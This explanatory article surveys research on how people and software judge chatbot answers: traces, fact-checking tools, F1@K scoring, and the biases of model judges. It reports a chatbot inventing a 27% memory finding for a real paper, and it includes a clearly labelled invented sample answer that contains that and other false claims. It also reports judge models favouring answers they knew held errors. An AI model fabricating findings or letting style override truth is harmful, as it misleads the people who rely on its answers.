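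Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that traces are persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Full traces increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, which gave the same overall accuracy as arguments on both sides. Summaries also slightly increased acceptance of right answers and slightly reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

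The groups were also small. Each acceptance rate comes from roughly 100 judgements, so the 7-point drop in accepted wrong answers could easily be due to chance. Presenting arguments on both sides is promising but needs a larger test.

The value of arguments against an answer also depends on how often the model is right. If it were right 90% of the time and readers accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, those who saw both sides would judge 66% of answers correctly and those who saw traces 72%. A reader who accepted every answer would judge 90% correctly. These arguments are most useful when the model is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

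Readers were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They were most likely to say that the argument in favour had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, though a different model had written that argument afterwards. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a trace that is hard to follow may be a warning sign.

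A much larger study, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), examined how traces affect people who have to solve the problems themselves. Its 559 participants were each given ten logic problems of the kind used in the entrance test for US law schools, and had to consult an AI model at least once per problem. The models answered only five of the ten correctly.

| What the AI showed | Problems solved | Problems people thought they had solved | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
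|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Answer and summary | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace first | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because both groups used GPT-5. The summary increased trust and made the AI more pleasant to use, but people solved no more problems with it. Both groups overestimated their scores by about two problems.

People who saw full traces did worse, but the length of the traces may not be the cause. GPT-5 doesn't show its full reasoning, so this group used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and had to press a button to see its final answer. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but the models could still have differed in how clearly they reasoned, and the button could also have changed people's behaviour.

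None of the formats helped people recognise their own mistakes. When Fernandes and colleagues compared people's confidence in their right and wrong answers, the AUC was about 0.59 with the answer alone, 0.59 with a summary and 0.56 with a full trace. These values resemble those Steyvers and colleagues found, but participants in that earlier study rated the model's answers, while these participants rated their own after using the AI.

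Fernandes and colleagues also found that people who enjoyed using the AI more tended to overestimate their scores more, but trust in the AI didn't show the same link. They think people may mistake how easily they can read an answer for how well they understand it, much as Reber and Schwarz's participants were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. The link with enjoyment is a correlation, and people may have enjoyed the task more because they felt they were doing well.

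### When wrong advice replaces "I don't know"

A chatbot can also change whether people attempt an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Participants faced difficult questions, designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong, and could always decline to answer.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that people said "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI and only 3% of the time with it. With AI, their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The effect was similar whether people asked for the advice or just saw it on the screen.

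Accuracy fell partly because all the advice people received was wrong. If the chatbot had usually been right, the same willingness to follow it would have raised their accuracy. The near disappearance of "I don't know" is more worrying, because nearly half of the responses without AI had said this, and not knowing could have led people to look for a better source.

When Marcoccia and colleagues used financial incentives to reward right answers and penalise wrong ones, people sought and followed the AI's advice less, answered more accurately and declined to answer more often. They still declined far less often than people without AI.

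Comparing advice with no advice doesn't show how much of this effect comes from a fluent or confident tone. People might have followed the same wrong answers just as readily if the AI had given them in one hesitant word. Testing that would require showing everyone the same wrong answer, hedged for some and confidently stated for others, and letting both groups answer "I don't know".

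## Checking a single answer claim by claim

A reader who checks an answer's claims one at a time doesn't have to rely on its tone. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an error that few readers would have noticed any other way. In April 2026, Illingworth asked the chatbot Claude to summarise a paper co-written with Kirsten Jack, and Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with two community groups and analysed the poems to learn what people knew and thought about environmental change. They didn't study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper.

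Illingworth points out that a number like 27% makes a sentence feel as if someone has checked it. But a model can write "27%" as easily as "a lot", so the number isn't evidence that anyone measured anything. It does make the claim easier to check, because anyone can search the paper for it.

### Working through one answer

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot whether Illingworth and Jack's paper "Rhyme and reason" shows that writing poetry helps people remember facts about climate change. The answer below is invented, but the 27% figure and the wrong date in it come from the summary Illingworth received.

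> Yes, it definitely does. In their 2019 paper, Illingworth and Jack ran poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol, where participants wrote poems about environmental change. The Bristol group probably included people seeking asylum. People who wrote poems later remembered 14 facts on average, compared with 11 for people who didn't, so poetry boosts memory by 27%. Poetry is also a wonderful way to bring people together.

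**Before reading the answer, the teacher should write down what would make it right.** A right answer would say yes or no, what the researchers measured, and whom they compared. Someone who reads the answer first may start to wonder whether 27% is a big improvement and forget to ask whether anyone measured memory.

Before deciding what to check, the teacher needs to find the chatbot's answer to the question, which here is "yes", and see which claims in the paragraph support it. Some responses don't give a definite answer. If the chatbot had said only that poetry "can play a role in learning", checking its claims would not have answered the question.

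**Listing the claims in bare form** helps because a whole sentence is often too large to judge. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts it didn't. The teacher puts words like "definitely" in a separate column, so that they don't make a claim look more likely but can still be used to judge calibration.

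Going through the answer sentence by sentence helps, because people miss claims. In *FactReview* (2026), participants listed the checkable claims in research papers by hand. On average, they found 68% of the claims that people and software found combined.

| Claim | Stated certainty | Does "yes" depend on it? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper shows that writing poetry helps people remember facts about climate change | "definitely" | This is the conclusion | False |
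| The paper came out in 2019 | none | No | False (2018) |
| The researchers ran workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol | none | No | True |
| Participants wrote poems about environmental change | none | Yes | True |
| The Bristol group included people seeking asylum | "probably" | No | True |
| People who wrote poems remembered 14 facts on average | none | Yes | False |
| People who didn't write poems remembered 11 | none | Yes | False |
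| 14 is 27% more than 11 | none | No | True |

The remark about bringing people together is an opinion that has no bearing on the question, so the teacher leaves it out.

To find the claims the conclusion depends on, the teacher asks of each one whether "yes" would still follow if the claim were false. "Yes" would still follow if the date were wrong, but not if nobody had counted the facts people remembered. The 27% isn't essential either, since 14 is more than 11 whatever the percentage. Marking the essential claims saves time in a long answer, because Illingworth estimates that it takes about two minutes to open a source and check one figure.

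**The teacher can then check those claims against something that doesn't come from the model.** A calculation confirms the percentage, since 14 ÷ 11 is about 1.27. But this shows only that the percentage follows from the two averages, and the model could have invented all three numbers. To check the averages, the teacher has to open the paper, which contains no memory test.

Finding the right source is often the hard part. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested software that searches for evidence and then judges a claim. Its accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when they replaced the evidence it had found with the right evidence. On claims about the climate from social media, language models did worse with search results than with no evidence. The teacher should therefore look up the paper itself, because a general search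 for poetry and memory could turn up a different study that seems to support the answer.

**Score correctness, completeness, calibration and clarity separately.** A single mark would let a clear style make up for a false conclusion.

- Correctness: the conclusion is false, and so are three of the other seven claims.
- Completeness: the answer says yes or no and describes a comparison, but leaves out what the researchers actually did with the poems.
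- Calibration: "definitely" goes with a false conclusion and "probably" with a true detail, so the stated certainty is misleading here.
- Clarity: good, since the answer and the reason for it are easy to find.

The share of true claims is also a poor substitute for checking the conclusion. Four of the eight claims are true, so the factual precision is 50%. Adding twelve true claims about the workshops would raise it to 80%, but the answer to the teacher's question would still be wrong.

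Min and colleagues give a short biography of Mary I of England as an example of an answer that is true but incomplete. It explains how she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen.

Some claims don't have a clear verdict. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checked claims in AI news reports and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One disputed claim was about what "most states" openly say about the UN Security Council, and it wasn't clear how many states would count as "most". People may agree more easily on a narrower question. In *DEER* (2025), two people judged whether cited sources supported 100 claims, and their agreement was 0.80 on a similar scale. It therefore helps to record whether a source supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

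### How software checks claims

Researchers who compare models need to check far more claims than they could by hand. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check one biography, so they also built an automatic version, FActScore. A language model splits the text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The software searches Wikipedia for relevant passages, and a model checks whether they support each fact. The score is the share of facts that are supported.

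For three chatbots of the time, the best versions of FActScore came within two percentage points of the scores people gave. But errors on single claims can cancel out in an overall score. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true, and the software rejects 15 true ones and accepts 15 false ones. It will report the correct score of 60% despite misclassifying 30 claims. Someone deciding which claims to believe needs the error rate for single claims.

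SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google instead of relying on Wikipedia. It also rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and drops claims that seem irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues compared both methods with their own checker, BAFE, on 786 claims from biographies.

| Checker | Where it looks for evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
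| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search if needed | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore did worst mainly because it rejects true claims that aren't on the page it uses to check them. For instance, the Wikipedia page about the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't include the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's page does.

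Splitting an answer can also change what its claims mean. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find that Smith opposes regulating healthcare, and the software may then reject a true statement.

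To see how often this happens, they wrote a fuller version of each claim, searched for evidence for both versions and compared the verdicts. Across four ways of extracting claims, including SAFE's, the verdicts differed for 12% to 14% of claims. For another 7% to 10%, both versions passed but the evidence for the short one didn't support the full one. Some of these differences may come from the searches, which can return different pages even for claims that mean the same thing.

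A checker can also miss a false claim by leaving it off the list of claims to check. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue in *VERISCORE* that FActScore and SAFE wrongly assume every claim can be verified. Their checker, VeriScore, lists only verifiable claims. Metropolitansky and Larson found that VeriScore's lists left out 44% of the checkable details in a set of chatbot answers, while SAFE's left out 13%. But SAFE's lists also included about three quarters of the uncheckable details.

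Most later checkers were designed to save time. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report that VeriScore makes about 60 model calls and searches to check a typical answer, which takes about 100 seconds. They trained a small model to list and judge all the claims at once, which made the process 6.6 times as fast. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to group related claims and search only when its confidence is low, so it needs about three searches per answer.

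Zheng and colleagues also measured how often each checker passes a claim it should reject. They used answers that people had labelled, and counted only the claims they could match to a labelled claim.

| Checker | Unsupported claims it passed |
|---|---|
| SAFE | 66% |
| VeriScore | 50% |
| FIRE, which keeps searching until it can decide | 48% |
| FActScore | 47% |
| VeriFastScore | 36% |
| EAVer | 36% |

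If an answer contains five false claims, even the best of these would pass about two of them.

Another test found almost the opposite problem, with VeriScore more often rejecting supported claims than accepting unsupported ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports two annotators' labels for 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. By those figures, it passed only about 4% of the unsupported claims (3 ÷ (3 + 65)), rather than 50%.

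The two tests used different answers and labels, and the false claims may have been much easier to spot in one than in the other. Amatya and colleagues tested answers from small models, which made many errors. A checker's error rate on one set of answers may not hold for another.

A rejected claim may also be true. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, factual precision fell by about 20 percentage points. An "unsupported" verdict from one of these tools is therefore a reason to look further.

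### Scoring precision and coverage together

Factual precision tends to fall as answers get longer, so a score based on precision alone favours short answers. According to *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), the developers of SAFE introduced a measure called F1@K to deal with this trade-off between quantity and quality. If an answer makes T claims and S of them have support, then:

precision = S ÷ T

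recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage. If K is 20, a long answer with 30 true claims and ten false ones earns full marks for coverage, but a short answer with ten claims, all true, does not.

| | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, all true | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
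| 40 claims, 30 true | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |

The answer with ten errors scores higher, but the short answer would score higher if K were 13 or less.

Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are testing, so an answer's score can change when other models write more. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. The score also depends on the exact formula. Rajendhran and colleagues' paper prints a version in which false claims also count towards recall, so the short answer could add ten false claims and still score 0.67.

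F1@K can also reward padding, because VeriScore counts any supported claim, whether or not it helps answer the question. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of biographies from the models that wrote at length. When they removed such claims from all the long answers they tested, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points. The real drop is probably smaller, because the model used to judge relevance was right about only 55% of the claims it removed.

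FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong date counts as much as an invented experiment. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures completeness against a list of facts the answer should contain, and can give the important ones more weight. This is closer to the teacher's list of what a right answer needs, though someone still has to decide which facts are important.

Precision is the better measure when a false claim would do more harm than a missing one. A lawyer writing a court filing would rather leave out five real cases than cite one that doesn't exist. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to make a similar case for preferring a model that declines to answer over one that guesses.

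| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

A ranking by right answers alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong ones.

But a model can also get high precision by saying almost nothing. One of the six models that Amatya and colleagues tested had learned to write one-sentence biographies that averaged fewer than one checkable claim. It had the highest precision of the six and the lowest F1@K. A precision score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of claims and the share of questions the model declined.

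### Checks that can mislead

Asking a model whether its answer is true is quick, but the model may repeat its mistake. Min and colleagues gave ChatGPT claims from biographies it had written, without sources, and asked whether each was true or false. By ChatGPT's verdicts, 90.1% of the claims were true, while people found support for only 58.3%.

Newer models are better at this. Without searching, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% of the unsupported claims in Zheng and colleagues' human-labelled set, fewer than SAFE did with searches. That is still a high error rate, and the model was not checking its own answers, where it might repeat the mistakes it made when writing them.

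Some checkers use a model's confidence to decide when to search. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes one, FaStFact, that settles a claim without looking for evidence if its confidence is at least 0.995. But confidence can be an imperfect signal. EAVer was right about 85% of the claims it marked as high confidence, 67% of those marked medium and 80% of those marked low. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims can seem familiar and lead to vague searches. For example, pages about Einstein may mention both the 1921 Nobel Prize and its presentation in 1922, which makes the two dates easy to confuse.

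An unopened citation is also poor evidence that a claim is true. In answers from the search-based chatbot Perplexity in 2023, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones. The likelihood ratio is 36.0 ÷ 37.6, or about 0.96, so the presence of a citation was almost no evidence that a sentence was true. Today's search tools may do better, but readers can't tell without opening the sources.

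Illingworth asks the chatbot for the original source of every number and factual statement, along with the exact sentence that supports it. The chatbot can invent both, so the reader still has to look up the source. Illingworth reports rarely getting invented references now, and says the usual problem is a real source that supports less than the summary claims. For example, a summary may present a correlation as a cause. The reader therefore has to check both that the source exists and that it supports the claim when read in context.

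Asking the same question again can expose a mistake if the model's answers differ, but the model may also repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi found that reasoning makes such repetition more likely. The Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning using the same parameters, so differences in training can't explain the result. From each model's eight attempts at a problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random match. If a model gives four wrong answers, three of them "12" and one "15", then three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.5.

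| Test | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched more often when the models reasoned in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. The models also got fewer problems wrong when they reasoned, so the remaining errors could have come from a different kind of problem. To rule this out, Althoubi compared only the problems that a model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. One comparison had too few such problems, and the other nine showed the same pattern.

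Agreement is still useful evidence. Qwen3-8B's right answers usually had more agreement than its wrong ones. The AUC for agreement among its answers on MATH-500 was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without, compared with 0.81 and 0.87 on the other four tests together.

Repeating a question can't reveal errors that a model makes consistently. Althoubi cites a study in which Tan and colleagues tested a method that detects errors by measuring how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Its AUC was 0.88 for errors that varied between attempts but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for errors the model repeated every time. Althoubi also cites Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is less certain because it comes from students' separate runs and nobody recorded the exact model version.

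If a question has one right answer and an AI answers it differently when asked again, at least one of its answers is wrong, and the reader knows to look further. The reader should check the claims the answer depends on even when repeated answers agree.

### When nothing can be checked

A reader who can't find a source, can't get past a paywall or doesn't have time to look can mark the claim "unverified" in their own list. Illingworth tells the chatbot to do the same with any claim that has no source, and never to fill the gap. A conclusion that depends on an unverified claim is also unverified, but otherwise the reader can drop the claim and keep the rest.

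The reader can then fall back on how often the model is right about similar questions, and on what a mistake would cost. Acting on the answer is worthwhile if:

chance of being right × benefit if right > chance of being wrong × harm if wrong

Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time. If someone asks what to use instead of buttermilk in a cake, a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good, so 90% is good enough. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, a wrong answer might do 100 times as much harm as a right one does good. The chance of being right would then have to be above 99% to justify acting on the answer, so the person should wait and ask a pharmacist.

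It can also help to ask the chatbot for arguments on both sides, or for a consequence of its answer that is easier to check. If a chatbot says a village shop closed last year and the reader can't find a report of it, they can phone the shop.

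## Comparing two answers with human raters or a model judge

Checking an answer claim by claim shows what is wrong with it, but it is slow. Researchers and developers who need thousands of verdicts usually show a paid rater or a model judge two answers to the same question and ask which is better. This is faster, but each verdict combines everything the judge liked. If a judge prefers the long answer about Sydney to "Canberra.", the verdict records only that preference and not the reasons for it.

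### Setting up the comparison

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, the two summaries were paraphrases by a single language model, so neither deserved to win. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, and later told the models that the labels were the wrong way round. The models then changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same. Some of these changes may be a reaction to the correction, since a model may treat a follow-up as a hint that its first verdict was wrong.

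Each pair should also be judged in both orders, because some judges favor an answer for its position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of verdicts for the first answer was within 0.2 percentage points of half, while Qwen 3 8B's was 19 points away from half. Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge when given the same pair again in the same order, so a judge that repeats its verdicts isn't necessarily a good one.

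If a judge picks different winners when the order of the two answers is swapped, a common rule is to call the pair a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried this rule with five judges, and it slightly raised their agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing, it lowered agreement for all five, and GPT-4o's agreement fell from 73% to 62%. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, so the rule turned every unstable verdict into an error, including those that had been right in one order. When one answer must win, it makes more sense to send such pairs to another judge.

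On ordinary questions, raters need a way to say that neither answer is better, but offering a tie isn't always enough. When Tapwal and colleagues simply asked which of two paraphrases was better, their judges almost never chose a tie.

Agreement figures can hide this weakness. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human verdicts on MT-Bench, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but the rate they give, about one third, would only bring kappa down to (0.849 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333), or 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the 84.9% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them.

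A rater who doesn't know Australia's capital has little except style to judge by, so a reference answer helps. It works best as a short list of the facts a right answer needs, like the one the teacher wrote before reading about poetry and memory. Raters who treat it as a model of wording or length repeat the mistake of ROUGE, the automatic grader that failed long answers whether or not they were true. A reference answer is less useful for open questions, such as how to deal with stress, because a good answer may mention none of the same things.

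It also helps to settle what is correct before asking which answer is better. Tapwal and colleagues tested a strict version of this method for comparing two summaries. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of both, quoting passages as evidence, and can't change the notes afterwards. It then scores each summary from the notes alone before picking a winner. The researchers padded one of two equivalent summaries and measured how many verdicts shifted towards the padded one.

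| How the judge decided | Verdicts that moved towards the padded summary |
|---|---|
| Straight to a verdict | 4 to 11 points |
| Considered the four criteria, then gave a verdict | 9 to 14 points |
| Fixed the evidence first | 0 to 2 points |

Listing criteria without fixing the evidence made things worse, perhaps because a judge can count padding as completeness. Judges that fixed the evidence first also called 82% to 94% of near-identical pairs a tie. Those verdicts were right, but a judge that called every pair a tie would also resist padding, so a fuller test would use pairs in which one summary is better.

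Soumik's results on LLMBar partly fill this gap, since one answer in every pair is better. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 74% to 87%. Three of the other judges gained three or four points and one didn't change. Asking for scores on five criteria in the same reply as the verdict made little difference to most judges, but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's agreement from 67% to 59%.

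### How raters rank deliberate flaws

Raters may do better if they answer separate questions about accuracy and style. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) tested this with deliberately flawed answers. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, and the researchers edited by hand any that lacked the intended flaw. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major ones included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Other answers had no factual errors but contained the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind of answer came in lengths of about 50 and 100 words.

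The 377 crowd workers and two models, GPT-4 and Claude-1, compared these answers in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Twenty experts, all with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Every kind of answer started at 1000.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
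|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The difference between two ratings gives the share of comparisons an answer should win, with a tie counting as half a win:

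expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((other rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

By this formula, crowd workers would pick a long answer with several major errors over a short correct one 58% of the time, and experts would do so 31% of the time. GPT-4 would pick a long answer with several minor errors over the short correct one 65% of the time. It would also pick an answer with major factual errors over one with bad grammar 63% of the time, compared with 22% for the experts. In some cases, GPT-4 identified the factual errors and still picked the longer answer.

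Some of this preference comes from the instructions, which asked GPT-4 and Claude-1 to consider the level of detail. A correct answer of 50 words also contains less information than one of 100, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of padding. But it does show that when judges give a single verdict, detail or good grammar can outweigh the truth.

Wu and Aji then asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The ratings for accuracy gave very different results for GPT-4:

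| GPT-4's expected preference | Overall verdict | Accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Several minor errors (100 words) over correct (50 words) | 65% | 28% |
| Major factual errors over grammar mistakes (both 100 words) | 63% | 22% |

GPT-4 still favored longer answers, but now mainly when rating helpfulness, where it would choose the long answer with minor errors over the short correct one 80% of the time. Bad grammar also seems to have lowered its accuracy ratings. Answers with bad grammar but no factual errors got 1018, compared with 1200 for the correct answers, though the grammar may sometimes have obscured what an answer meant.

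Asking about accuracy separately didn't help the crowd workers spot errors. Their accuracy ratings for short answers were 963 when the answer was correct and 955 when it had several major errors. People who haven't checked the facts can't give a useful accuracy rating, however clear the question is.

Anyone who needs a single winner must still combine the ratings. One option is to compare accuracy first and use helpfulness only when the two answers are about equally accurate. This keeps an answer's length and detail from offsetting its errors.

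### Testing a judge by changing only its style cues

GPT-4 and Claude-1 are old models, and a newer judge may have different biases. Evaluators can test for these directly by taking a pair in which one answer is known to be better, changing only the style of one answer, and checking whether the verdict changes.

A test of whether padding sways a judge has to pad each answer in turn. If a judge favors padding, the worse answer will win some comparisons it should lose when it is padded, which reveals the bias. Padding the better answer will only make that judge look more accurate. A bias against padding shows up only when the better answer is padded. CALM, a collection of such tests that Ye and colleagues published in 2025, padded the worse answer, so it couldn't detect a bias against padding.

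A verdict can also change by chance, because many models don't answer identically every time. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore reran CALM's tests and sent each unedited pair twice. The consistency rate (CR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge sees the unedited pair again. The robustness rate (RR) is the share that stay the same after the edit. The *excess* is the difference:

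E = CR − RR

Suppose a judge gives the same verdict 96% of the time when it sees an unedited pair again, but only 82% of the time after padding is added. With padding, 18 verdicts in 100 change, but four would probably have changed anyway, which leaves an excess of 14 percentage points.

This slightly understates the effect of padding, because chance sometimes reverses a change that the padding caused. If padding changes a share q of the verdicts and chance independently changes a share r, a verdict ends up different only when exactly one of the two acts:

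1 − RR = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

Since r is 1 − CR, the excess is q(1 − 2r). In the example, r is 0.04, so q is 0.14 ÷ 0.92, or about 15%. The correction is small for a consistent judge, and Lukassen and colleagues use the simpler figure.

Repeating the comparison in the same order matters more when the judge is inconsistent. Swapping the order of the answers changed 15% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts, but repeating the comparison without a swap also changed 9%. The difference is only 6 points, which is weaker evidence of a preference for one position than the 15% alone would suggest.

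Like the tests by Ji and colleagues, CALM includes edits that should change the verdict. It replaces the better answer's reasoning with nonsense but keeps the final result. In one example, the price of a pen depends on "the square root of a dragon's scale". GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to the other answer in 62% of these cases, and the judges released in 2026 did so in 89% to 97%. These errors are obvious, so a good score doesn't show that a judge would detect a wrong date or a missing step.

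### What the judges of 2026 reward and punish

Lukassen and colleagues tested two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026. The table gives the excess in points.

| Judge | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer | Emotional tone | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer | Order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 | 17 | 13 | 7 | 37 |
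| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 30 | 12 | 14 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 | 38 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 | 29 | 14 | 31 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 | 31 | 9 | 35 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 | 35 | 12 | 29 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 | 35 | 12 | 26 | 6 |

The excess doesn't show whether a judge moved towards an edited answer or away from it, so the researchers also counted how often the edited answer won. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, padding raised the worse answer's win rate by 13 percentage points and the better answer's by 9. The five newer judges penalised padding, even though they had all been instructed to ignore length, and the better answer's win rate fell by 10 to 19 points when it was padded. If only the worse answer had been padded, as in CALM, these judges would have seemed almost unaffected by length.

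Emotional tone had a larger effect. The researchers used versions of each answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, such as an angry solution to a price problem that begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The better answer lost 55 to 77 points with the newer judges when it had one of these tones. The worse answer lost at most 4 points, because it rarely won anyway. The tone column averages the two cases, so its figures are about half as large as the effect on the better answer.

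Citations also made the newer judges less likely to prefer an answer, though they had the opposite effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The better answer lost 32 to 39 points when a citation was added to it. But every citation was invented, and some were absurd. One answer about the life of a bird quoted Nelson Mandela on the last step of leaving the nest. Penalizing such an answer may be reasonable. Lukassen and colleagues accept this, and point out that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges penalize those too.

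They also warn that the AI model that wrote the padded and emotional versions may have changed more than length or tone. The padding and tone tests used mathematics and science questions, and both answers to each question were meant to be correct. The worse answer was only less clear, like the solution that ends "the pen's a dollar, dude". Padding or an angry tone can make the better answer less clear too, so a judge that then prefers the other one may be right.

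Because both answers in each pair are correct, these tests can't show how often padding or tone makes a judge choose a false answer over a true one. Measuring that would require pairs in which only one answer is correct. The results do show that wording can strongly affect a judge's choice between two correct answers, so the judge's verdict shouldn't be treated as a finding about correctness.

The study also covers eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each answer without writing any text. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the newer judges and were about six times as fast. But when the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The order of the answers biased all eight models, but asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes this bias.

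These models show that editing only the better answers, or only the worse ones, can be misleading. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when a citation was added to the worse answer, but fell to 41% when it was added to the better one. Accuracy rose in the first case because the judge avoided citations, which were on the worse answers, and not because it had become better at recognising quality.

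Turning a language model into a decision model can also add a bias. Perplexity Decider and Clef are decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, while the decision models changed 26 and 27. The study can't show whether the cause is the extra training, the form of the request or something else.

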